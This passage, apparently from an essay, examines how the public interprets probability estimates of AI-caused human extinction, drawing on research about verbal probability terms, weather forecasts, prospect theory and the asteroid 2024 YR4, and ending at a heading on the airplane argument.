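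Adding a number to a word like "unlikely" helps only if the number comes first. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely (20% chance)" and "20% chance (unlikely)". People given "unlikely" or "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to choose outcomes at the very end of the range or beyond it. This tendency disappeared when the number came first, so people seem to give the most weight to the first part of the expression.

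Sea levels can rise by different amounts, while extinction either happens or it doesn't. But people who hear that an AI catastrophe is "unlikely" may still conclude that experts don't consider it realistic.

### "AI could kill us all"

"Could" doesn't tell readers how likely something is. The sentence "AI could kill everyone" is true whether the chance is 0.01% or 60%. A 0.01% chance might justify some research funding, whereas a 60% chance would justify stopping the technology altogether.

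Kent lists "could" among the acceptable substitutes for "possible" when nobody can give odds, but he points out that it can also refer only to ability. "The Soviets could develop such a radar" may mean only that they are able to, with no evidence that they are doing it. "AI could kill us all" has the same ambiguity. It may mean that a future AI system would be capable of killing everyone, or that there is a realistic chance that it will.

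Coxon's sentence gives no probability, so listeners have to supply one. Kent thought that "possible" in ordinary speech suggests fairly low odds, perhaps anything below 40%, 30% or 20%. But Coxon's phrase "earnestly believe" makes AI's builders sound strongly convinced without making the outcome any more probable. One reader may conclude that the builders expect to die, and another that they only can't rule it out. L'Express attributed Hubinger's 10% to Coxon, perhaps because his sentence seemed incomplete without a number.

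Clark's "non-zero chance" sounds more mathematical but adds nothing to "could". Kent notes that statisticians and scientists sometimes define "possible" as "non-zero probability".

Stronger phrases such as "could very well" and "a very real possibility" don't solve the problem, because they suggest higher odds without specifying how high. "Serious possibility" caused trouble in 1951 for the same reason. Kent suspected that writers like such phrases because they sound definite but free the writer of responsibility for the estimate. That is sometimes unfair, because a researcher may say "could" when she has no idea of the odds. The word is right in that case, though she should add that she can't put a probability on it.

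### The case for words

The best argument for using words is that they don't imply a measurement. According to Budescu and colleagues, the IPCC chose words partly because some of the events it describes are ambiguous and the sources of uncertainty are hard to specify or measure. Words also let scientists who disagree about a number sign the same report. These reasons apply even more to AI extinction. Hinton's "10% to 20%" looks like the same kind of number as NASA's 3% for an asteroid, although he calls such estimates wild guesses.

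*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that a number can express a judgement as well as a measurement. A speaker who says "My guess is 10% to 20%" tells listeners how likely they think a catastrophe is, without claiming to have measured it. Calling it "a serious risk" would not give listeners that estimate.

Probability words are vague in ways the speaker doesn't intend. A scientist who writes "very likely" may have 90–95% in mind, while some readers imagine 60%. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication", because people assume that everyone understands the word as they do. A speaker who is unsure can give a numerical range and choose its width, and readers notice how wide it is. In the 2009 study, the typical reader's own range for "very likely" was 11 percentage points wide when the sentence gave a narrow range, and 23 points when it gave the IPCC's wide one.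 Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its authors narrow the standard range for a term when the evidence allowed, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

People may also object to numbers less than expected. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in which analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit added scores out of ten to their words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first, partly because the figures might look scientifically calculated, but they got used to them and paid more attention to their estimates. Numbers can also protect a forecaster's credibility after an event judged unlikely happens, according to *When unlikely outcomes occur*.

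Words still do some things better than numbers, and a negative phrase can be the right choice when the speaker wants listeners to set a worry aside. Hubinger wrote that "the risk from present models is low". In one experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, the similar phrase "the likelihood is low" led 86% of people to choose a reason why the event would not happen. Hubinger presumably wanted people to think the same way about current models.

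### Rewriting a warning

Suppose a researcher believes that the probability of AI causing human extinction by the end of 2036 is between 10% and 20%. The experiments suggest how people might interpret different versions of her warning, but they dealt with climate and foreign affairs, so the results may not apply to AI.

Using the IPCC scale, she would say, "It is unlikely that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2036." This is accurate, but many people would hear it as reassurance. They would think of reasons why extinction won't happen, and some would take the statement as a reply to colleagues who are more worried. Kent himself warned that calling an important event "unlikely" when it has a 30% chance would probably sound more negative than the writer intended.

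The sentence "There is a small chance that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2036" draws attention to the danger. In the climate experiments, people took similar phrases to mean 15% to 19% on average, which would suit her, but individual answers varied a lot. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million could agree with the sentence and learn nothing about her view.

The warning in numbers is, "I think there is a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2036." Listeners know what she believes and can compare it with other people's estimates. They may wonder how she calculated it, because "I think" only weakly signals that she didn't. They also have to decide for themselves whether 10% to 20% is a lot.

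She could combine words and numbers: "My best guess is a 10% to 20% chance, small but real, that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2036." The number comes before the description, which matters if people give most weight to what they read first. "Best guess" marks the figure as a judgement, and "small but real" keeps attention on the danger without suggesting that she expects it. A reporter who drops either the figures or "small but real" will still leave readers with roughly the right idea. "Unlikely (10% to 20%)" is easier to misreport, because a headline writer who cut the figures would leave only the claim that an AI researcher thinks extinction is unlikely.

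## How people understand the probability of an event that can happen only once

In a warning, a number is less vague than "unlikely" or "could", but listeners may still not know what it is a percentage of. If a doctor says that a pill gives 10% of patients a headache, the 10% refers to patients. "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036" states a single-event probability, which is the probability of one event that will either happen or not. It doesn't mention a group like the doctor's patients, so listeners have to work out for themselves what the 10% refers to.

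People can misunderstand the probability of a single event without anyone noticing. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac. Many became anxious. He later told patients instead that three to five out of every ten people he treated had such problems, which seemed to worry them less. When he finally asked patients how they had understood the original warning, he learned that many had thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

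### "A 30% chance of rain tomorrow"

In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues paid 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens to say what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Participants chose the best and worst of three interpretations: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow.

When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that at least a little rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases when the weather looks as it does today. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose this answer, a quarter chose rain for 30% of the time, and a few chose rain in 30% of the region. In each of the four European cities, only a fifth to a third of people chose the correct answer, and the most popular answer was 30% of the time. Europeans also picked the correct answer as the worst of the three more often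 than either of the others, and one person in Milan called it "most absurd".

The wrong answers, that it will rain for 30% of the time or in 30% of the region, imply that rain is certain rather than possible. Several people in New York and Berlin, when explaining the forecast in their own words, said it meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

More experience with such forecasts helped only a little, and across the European cities it didn't lead to better answers. Amsterdam's forecasts had included rain probabilities since 1975 and Berlin's since the late 1980s, while the mass media in Athens didn't use them at all. *How well do Germans understand weather risks* (Research in Germany, 2020) reports that only a fifth of respondents in a later German survey knew what a 30% chance of rain meant. Begley, in *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*, quotes the psychologist Susan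 Joslyn, who studied 450 American college students, as saying that about half the population understands such forecasts.

The five-city study may exaggerate the confusion. None of its three options was simply "a 3 in 10 chance that it rains at all", which is how many people put it in their own words. Some of these people may have chosen "30% of the time" because "30% of the days like tomorrow" sounded odd. In a 1980 study of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, only 3% chose the option about time and 3% the one about area, perhaps because the two most popular options were longer and more detailed. But 56% made a different mistake and took the forecast to mean the chance of rain somewhere in the area, rather than at a given point in it.

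People's interpretations also had little effect on what they said they would do. On average, people who chose the days interpretation would take an umbrella if the chance of rain was at least 56%, compared with 54% for those who chose time and 51% for those who chose region. People can use rain forecasts sensibly without being able to explain them, presumably because they have seen many forecasts and know how often they got wet afterwards. They have no such experience with forecasts of extinction.

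### Ten percent of what?

Listeners could interpret a 10% chance of extinction within ten years in at least four ways:

| 10% of what? | What the listener thinks the speaker means |
|---|---|
| Possible futures | Of 100 ways the next ten years could go, everyone dies in 10 |
| People | AI will kill about 830 million people |
| Experts | One AI expert in ten expects extinction |
| Complete certainty | The speaker believes it as strongly as she would expect to draw a red ball from a jar where 10 of the 100 balls are red |

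The last interpretation is correct, because p(doom) is a subjective probability. The weather studies don't show how many people would choose each of the others, but they suggest which mistakes to expect. Taking a 10% p(doom) to mean that one expert in ten expects extinction is the same mistake as taking a 30% chance of rain to mean that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expect rain.

Hubinger wrote "all humans", so readers would be unlikely to think he meant a tenth of humanity. That mistake is easier to make with a "10% chance of AI catastrophe". In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, one of the 10% forecasts was for the deaths of more than 10% of people, and a hurried reader could confuse the two figures.

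Imagining 100 possible futures is close to the correct interpretation. A young woman in Athens explained a 30% chance of rain this way: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." People can count such futures in a computer game. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute test AI forecasters with the strategy game Freeciv because they can replay a saved game many times and see how often each outcome occurs. Nobody can replay the real world, and even if they could, a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance might not expect it in 10 of 100 replays.

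### Chance and lack of knowledge

Psychologists distinguish between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Uncertainty about an upcoming coin toss is aleatory, while uncertainty about whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile is epistemic, because the answer is already fixed.

*Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) begins with Barack Obama's decision to attack a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been living. Obama later called it "a 55/45 situation". But bin Laden either lived there or didn't, so if Obama could have replayed that night 100 times, whether bin Laden lived there would have been the same every time.

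The danger from AI could be similar. Suppose human survival depends only on whether a certain training method makes superintelligence safe. If the method works, humanity survives in all 100 replays, and if it doesn't, everyone dies in all 100. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance thinks the method probably works. The 100 futures in the table all fit what she knows, but some of them may be impossible.

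Uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from both a lack of knowledge and chance. We are unsure whether a safety method works mostly because we lack knowledge, while whether a war breaks out at a bad moment is partly chance. New evidence can reduce a lack of knowledge, as it did with asteroid 2024 YR4, but it can't remove chance.

People tend to use phrases such as "I am 70% sure" for a lack of knowledge and phrases such as "there is a 70% chance" for randomness (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016, *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*). The researchers found 965 statements of either kind in New York Times articles from 2008 and 2009. Speakers used words such as "chance" or "likely" in 94% of predictions based on calculation or logic, but in only 51% of those based on intuition or no stated source.

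Listeners notice the difference too. In one experiment, students read that one man was "70% sure" he would win a poker tournament and another thought there was "a 70% chance" he would win. They decided which man was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. On average, the students gave the answer the researchers had predicted on 7.8 of ten such questions, compared with 5 for guessing.

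So "a 10% chance" of extinction may sound as though it comes from statistics or a calculation. Saying "I am 10% sure that AI will kill everyone" would avoid this, but it sounds unnatural. In another experiment by Ülkümen and colleagues, students chose the more natural wording for an event and then filled in a percentage. When they filled in 50% or less, they had chosen "chance" rather than "sure" 68% of the time. This makes it hard to state a low p(doom) naturally without seeming to have calculated it. The experiments were about everyday events, so we don't know how strong the effect would be for AI.

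Hubinger wrote "I personally think it is >10%", which matches neither wording but makes clear that this is his opinion. Headline writers soon changed this to "there's 10% chance", and without "I personally think", the figure sounds more like a fact about the world.

### "It could as well be 90%"

Xataka, a Spanish technology site, called Hubinger's 10% estimate frightening but absolutely meaningless. It argued that nobody had measured the probability and no evidence supported the figure, so it could just as well be 90% or 0%.

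Xataka is right that nobody has measured the probability of AI extinction and that the estimate is subjective. Readers needed to know this if they took Hubinger's figure for a measured rate, like the death rate on American roads.

Believing that an event has a 10% chance of happening is very different from believing it has a 90% chance. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks, half-jokingly, why anyone should still invest in a pension. Someone who believes the chance is 10% should keep paying into one, because she will probably live to need it, though she might reasonably stop if she believed it was 90%.

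The two figures also require different beliefs about AI. Xataka itself lists four things that would have to happen: people build systems far superior to themselves, those systems help develop their successors, this progress is fast, and the systems become too autonomous to stop. If extinction followed whenever all four happened, and each was equally likely given the ones before it, a 10% chance of extinction would mean that each had a probability of about 56% (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.10). A 90% chance would mean about 97% for each. Someone could see evidence that 97% is too high for fast progress and still think fast progress more likely than not. A 0% chance would mean that at least one of the four is impossible, and a lack of evidence cannot show that.

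Xataka points out that Coxon's decision to give up his stake in Anthropic shows that he believes his warning, but not that the warning is correct. Similarly, Hubinger's number reflects what a well-informed person believes, but it is only weak evidence about what AI will do.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a more careful criticism. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses rather than facts, and she has written that forecasts of AI catastrophe vary too widely to tell us much about the world. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, also object to the lack of a reference class, but they call the estimates unreliable, and an unreliable estimate still has a meaning.

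### Who was right?

Suppose Ruth gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, Daniel gives 0.1%, and we start out thinking each is equally likely to have the right probability. Ten years later, everyone is still alive. Ruth had given that outcome a 90% chance and Daniel had given it 99.9%, so the odds in favor of Ruth's figure are now 0.9/0.999, or about 0.90 to 1. We would now give her a 47% chance of being right instead of 50%, although her estimate was a hundred times Daniel's.

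If AI does kill everyone, the odds shift to 100 to 1 in Ruth's favor (0.1/0.001), but no one will be alive to judge the forecasts. If both repeated their forecasts every decade, humanity would have to survive about 220 years before the odds reached 10 to 1 against her.

Critics often object that nobody can test the warnings. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in a CNN report carried by Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove scientific claims. Ruth's 10% and Daniel's 0.1% both fail this test, as does any confident claim that the risk is close to zero.

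Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told CNN that policy and legislation need measurable evidence and a chain of physical steps. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the exact method an AI would use doesn't matter much, because an AI that could improve itself would find ways that humans can't imagine. He may be right, since we can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing the moves. But that prediction is based on many earlier games, and humanity has never competed with a superintelligence.

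### Forecasts that people can check

People can check forecasts of smaller harms, such as an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median superforecaster, someone with a top record on short-range questions, gave this a 70% chance, while members of the public gave it 35%. Some of the institute's other questions will have answers much sooner, such as how much Americans will report losing to cybercrime in 2026. They reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and for 2026 the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

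However, if Ruth and Daniel agree about cybercrime and accidents and disagree only about superintelligence, such forecasts won't show which of them is right about extinction. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find more useful questions. They collected 75 questions whose answers would change people's views about AI risk.

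For example, suppose Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance that by 2030 AI systems will build a better successor without help from human researchers, and Daniel thinks there is a 10% chance. If it happens, the odds shift by six to one in Ruth's favor, and if it doesn't, they shift by a little more than two to one in Daniel's. We would learn much more from either result than from ten years of survival. Still, Ruth could be right that AI will improve itself and wrong that this will kill everyone.

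A forecaster's good record on other subjects may not help much either. According to a post on Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. The post counts this as a failure but notes that some experts attribute the mistakes to a run of bad luck rather than a flaw in the method.

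The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the organizers of a 2022 forecasting tournament had to judge predictions about events many decades away. They could, for example, compare how well participants predicted each other's views. This shows who understands the other side's arguments, but both sides could still be wrong about AI.

### Presenting the number as a belief

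Since nobody can check an extinction forecast directly, a speaker should at least make clear that it is her own judgement. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that weather forecasters explain what their percentage refers to and rule out the common misunderstandings. For rain, they can say that it falls in 3 out of 10 cases when meteorologists make this prediction. An AI researcher has no such cases to count, but she can describe her belief:

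"I think there is about a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036. That's about as likely as drawing a red ball from a jar where 10 of the 100 balls are red. The 10% is my judgment, not a measurement. It isn't the share of people who would die or the share of experts who expect this to happen."

This statement is too long for a headline, and reporters will probably keep only the first sentence, so that sentence needs to include "I think". Someone who hears the whole statement can ask the speaker why she believes it and what would change her mind.

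## How people respond to small probabilities of catastrophe

A listener who understands that 10% is the speaker's own judgement still has to decide whether 10% is a lot. Most people have little to judge such a probability of extinction by. Few would carry an umbrella for a 5% chance of rain, but almost everyone would stay off a bridge that had a 5% chance of collapsing. In experiments, people sometimes act as if a small probability were several times larger than it is, and sometimes as if it were zero.

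### Probability weighting

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed prospect theory to describe how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people multiply how good or bad an outcome feels by a decision weight, which depends on the outcome's probability but usually differs from it. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured these weights in *Advances in Prospect Theory* by having 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. The typical student thought a 5% chance of losing $100 (an average loss of $5) was as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 1% chance of losing $400 (an average loss of $4) was as bad as losing $14 for certain.

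They fitted this formula to the students' choices about losses:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g), with g = 0.69

p is the stated probability and w(p) is its decision weight. If g were 1, the two would be equal. When g is 0.69, a 10% chance gets a decision weight of about 17%. To calculate this, add 0.1^0.69 (about 0.204) and 0.9^0.69 (about 0.930) to get 1.134, raise that sum to the power of 1/0.69 to get 1.200, and divide 0.204 by the result.

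| Stated probability of a loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

When money is at stake, people give a 10% chance only about four times as much weight as a 1% chance, though it is ten times as large. Going from zero to 1% adds four points of weight, while going from 9% to 10% adds only one. So if people weigh extinction the same way, hearing that the chance is 1% rather than zero should affect them a good deal, and hearing that it is 10% rather than 9% should hardly affect them.

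Decision weights describe people's choices, not their beliefs, so someone can hear "5%", repeat it correctly a week later, and still act as if it were 11%.

The formula is least reliable where p(doom) figures are lowest. Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so the 4% weight for a 1% chance is an extrapolation. They also say that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Prospect theory in general has held up well, at least for money. Inter Press Service's *The Science Behind Human Irrationality Just Passed a Huge Test* (2020) reports that researchers asked more than 4,000 people in 19 countries the 17 questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, and found the same tendencies on 16 of them. But that study didn't test the 1992 formula, and nobody has measured decision weights for human extinction.

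### Learning the odds from experience

Tversky and Kahneman's students read the probabilities on a screen. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) found that people who learn the odds by trial and error tend to make the opposite mistake and give rare events too little weight. Half of the study's 100 students read a description of each gamble. The other half could click two buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid before choosing one for real money.

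One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had clicked the buttons.

Many students had rarely or never seen the large loss. The typical student clicked only about 15 times per problem, or roughly seven times per button, and seven clicks have a 48% chance of missing an outcome with a 10% probability (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its true rate chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent outcomes, which usually don't include a rare event.

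Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that the apparent underweighting of rare events in decisions from experience was mostly sampling error. A student who never saw a rare loss had no idea it was possible, so she didn't give it too little weight. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error doesn't fully explain the effect.

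A warning about AI extinction is most like a written description of a risk. Readers of Hubinger's post learned the probability from a sentence, and no one can learn it from experience, because AI has never caused extinction. But people do have experience of using AI without catastrophe. In an example from Hertwig and colleagues, parents read that a vaccine gives up to 1 child in 1,000 a high fever, while doctors who have vaccinated many children have hardly ever seen one. Someone who has asked a chatbot thousands of harmless questions may feel as relaxed as those doctors, but that experience is very weak evidence about superintelligence, whereas the doctors have good evidence about the vaccine.

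This suggests that people will react most strongly when they first read a warning, and less as ordinary days go by. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes a similar pattern with earthquake insurance in *Probability Neglect* (2002). Many more people have it just after an earthquake, and the proportion then falls steadily as memories fade. Concern about AI could fade even faster, since a warning is less memorable than an earthquake.

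### Zero or not zero

People often treat a situation as either safe or unsafe rather than reacting in proportion to a small probability. In insurance experiments that Sunstein describes, participants paid little or nothing to protect themselves when the probability of a loss was below some threshold, and far more than the average loss when it was above. In another study, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt if the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 (1 in 4 million) per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that adds up to 1%.

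People could also ignore the risk of an AI catastrophe because it is small on any given day. A constant risk that adds up to 10% over ten years is about 1 in 35,000 per day. Someone deciding how to spend the day can ignore that, but if she does so every day, she will ignore the whole 10%.

Thresholds also mean that an average can hide two very different reactions. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found that many people would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. If half the public ignores a 1% chance of extinction and the other half treats it as 8%, the average weight is 4%, as the formula predicts, even though nobody treats the chance as 4%.

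That study is especially relevant to AI because some participants were given only a vague probability of loss. Compared with participants who knew the odds, they were less likely to refuse to pay anything, and those who did pay offered more. Their offers depended much more on how worried they were than on how likely they thought the loss was. Making the vague probability 1,000 times larger hardly changed the amount they would pay.

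People also struggle to distinguish one very low probability from another. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. According to Sunstein, participants would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The amounts were also about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. Each person saw only one of these probabilities and had no way of knowing whether it was high for a chemical plant. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need a good deal of context, including comparisons with risks they already have a feeling for.

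Seeing two probabilities side by side does not always make people respond in proportion to the difference. In one British study of road injuries, people were willing to pay only 20% more to reduce their risk by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000.

Most published p(doom) figures are far higher than 1 in 650, so these results matter mainly for the lowest estimates. People who read that LeCun's figure is below 0.01% would probably react the same way if it were below 0.0001%, because both sound like "almost never".

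Sunstein points out that a person may reasonably treat a 1 in 500,000 risk as zero, but a regulator shouldn't if 200 million people face it, because about 400 of them would die. Extinction is different because a single event would kill everyone. A 1% chance of dying in the next ten years is not unusual for a middle-aged adult, which may be why a 1% chance of extinction doesn't sound alarming.

### Fear and probability

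Strong emotions can make people even less sensitive to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment in which they might get a short, painful electric shock. They asked others the same question about a possible loss of $20.

| Possible outcome | Typical payment to avoid a 1% chance | Typical payment to avoid a 99% chance |
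|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |

Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency, when intensely afraid, to think about the bad outcome and pay little attention to how likely it is. If people respond to extinction this way, a researcher who says "1%" will cause about as much alarm as one who says "10%".

People may pay less attention to the probability of a harm when it is described vividly, but the evidence is limited. Sunstein asked 83 law students in Chicago what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from their drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, the average payment rose from $71 to $194 if the question described the cancer plainly, and from $133 to $241 if it described the cancer in gruesome detail. The increase was smaller with the gruesome description, but the difference could have been due to chance. Sunstein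 and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, found a larger difference at Harvard, where payments rose from $59 to $241 with the plain description and only from $211 to $250 with the gruesome one, but one of their groups had just 13 people.

Another result from Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper has failed to replicate. They had found that an emotionally exciting prize, such as a kiss from a film star, became more popular relative to cash when the chance of winning was low. *Many Labs 2* (2018), a large international project, repeated this test and found a very small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's replication database entry *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. The repeat tested pleasant prizes, so it doesn't refute the result about shocks, but it is a reason to doubt the general theory that emotion makes people insensitive to probability.

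People's decisions may respond to probability even if their fear doesn't. In one study that Sunstein describes, people would pay less for investments that were more likely to lose money, but were about equally worried whatever the probability. Someone might therefore find a 1% and a 10% chance of AI catastrophe equally frightening and still support much stricter regulation at 10%.

Anger, like fear, can make people less sensitive to probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite a study in which people responded in the same way to a 1 in 100,000 risk and a 1 in a million risk from nuclear waste. Probability did affect their response to radon, a natural gas that can collect in basements and makes few people angry. AI is closer to nuclear waste, because companies are creating the risk. Coxon's accusation that they are "gambling with our lives" could anger people whether they think the chance of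 catastrophe is 1% or 20%.

However, extinction by AI may be too hard to imagine to frighten people much. An electric shock or a painful cancer is easier to picture than a computer program killing eight billion people, especially when the speaker doesn't explain how that would happen. The same 10% chance of extinction may terrify some listeners but not others, depending on whether they can imagine it happening.

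### Percentages and "1 in X"

The same probability can seem larger or smaller depending on how it is written. In 1997 the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi found that people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100. The second is almost twice as deadly, but people seem to have paid more attention to the number of deaths than to the size of the group.

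Experts make similar mistakes. In a 2000 study by Paul Slovic and colleagues, psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused. When they read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so, only 21% refused. The first wording may have made it easier to imagine violent people.

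"1 in X" is a poor format for comparing risks, because a larger X means a smaller risk. David Grimes and Gillian Snively tested this with women at medical clinics in 1999. They found that 73% of the women could say which of two risks was larger when both were given as rates per 1,000, but only 56% could when the same risks were given as "1 in X". A single risk can also seem larger as "1 in 10" than as "10 in 100", though later research found a smaller effect than first reported.

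Percentages are better when a reader has to compare several people's forecasts about AI. Most people can put 0.1%, 5% and 10% in order faster than 1 in 1,000, 1 in 20 and 1 in 10. "1 in 10" also makes it easier to misread a 10% chance of extinction as one person in ten dying. But we don't know how large any of these effects would be for extinction, because the studies dealt with groups of patients, while the 100 in a "10 out of 100" chance of extinction can only refer to possible futures. The format of a survey question can also change the estimates people give.

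Very small percentages are hard to interpret. When the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) announced that asteroid 2024 YR4 was no longer a threat, it gave the probability of impact as both 0.004% and 1 in 26,000.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroid 2024 YR4 gave the public a rare opportunity to follow a small probability of disaster as it changed from day to day. The asteroid was large enough to devastate a city, but not to threaten humanity. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024, and on January 27, 2025, every group calculating its orbit put the chance of an impact in December 2032 above 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues a warning. *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* (Howells, 2025), an article on the Planetary Society's website, explained that of the more than 37,000 near-Earth asteroids astronomers had found,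 this was the only one with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting Earth.

The probability then rose to 3.1%, which Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4's odds of hitting Earth in 2032* called a record for an asteroid of its size. It fell to 0.28% two days later and to 0.004% by February 24.

Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?* explains why the rise didn't mean the danger was growing, though it probably looked that way to anyone following the news. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a line 100 Earth widths long, with every point equally likely. If the Earth is somewhere on that line, the chance of an impact is about 1%. If better measurements shorten the line to 32 Earth widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If more measurements shorten the line again and the Earth is no longer on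 it, the chance drops to zero.

In slides dated February 4, IAWN said the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth would probably fall below 0.1% but might rise above 20%. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) attributed the final drop to new observations, which let the agency's experts calculate the asteroid's path more precisely.

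Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* says that the changing odds of an impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4 "ignited intrigue worldwide". Press reports like this can't show how worried people were, or whether they reacted differently to a 3% chance than to a 1% chance. Toshi Hirabayashi, who studies asteroids and wrote the Popular Science article, points out that a probability without context may not give the public much guidance. Astronomers also use the Torino scale, which combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do in a single rating from 0 to 10. The asteroid's highest rating was 3, which means that it deserved astronomers' attention.

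Officials had already agreed to issue a warning if an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth reached 1%, so they didn't have to judge whether 1% felt like a lot. When 2024 YR4 crossed that threshold, IAWN issued the warning and a group of space agencies began to discuss possible responses, according to Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*. P(doom) has no agreed threshold and no shared method of calculation. People who learned from 2024 YR4 that frightening percentages soon fall to zero should not expect the same of Hubinger's 10% estimate, because no comparable observations can settle it within weeks.

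## Risk comparisons, the airplane argument and expected value

People who warn about AI often use comparisons to convey that 10% is a lot, and the best-known is with an airplane. In early 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of a nonprofit that had until then mostly criticized social media, gave a talk about AI to heads of institutions and media organizations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. According to a transcript on The Singju Post, they said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they couldn't control AI. They compared this to boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that "everybody goes down".

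The argument reached a much larger audience on March 24, 2023, when Harris and Raskin opened a New York Times essay with it, written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) accused AI companies of racing "to put all of humanity on that plane". Raskin also used the comparison on NBC, where the presenter, Lester Holt, answered, "Leave me at the gate!" Holt had just asked Raskin what he thought of the researchers' estimate, and Raskin replied "I don't know!", according to the transcript in *Video Link*, a forum post. So a speaker can use the airplane argument to raise the alarm without having a p(doom) of their own.

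Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Half of the people who build AI think there is at least a 10% chance that it will kill everyone.
2. We should take their estimates as seriously as we would take engineers' estimates about their own plane.
3. We can refuse AI, as a passenger can refuse to board.
4. Nothing we would gain from the trip is worth a 10% chance of death.

A passenger who accepts all this would not board, but Harari and colleagues ask only that companies move at "whatever speed enables us to get this right".

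### Half of the engineers

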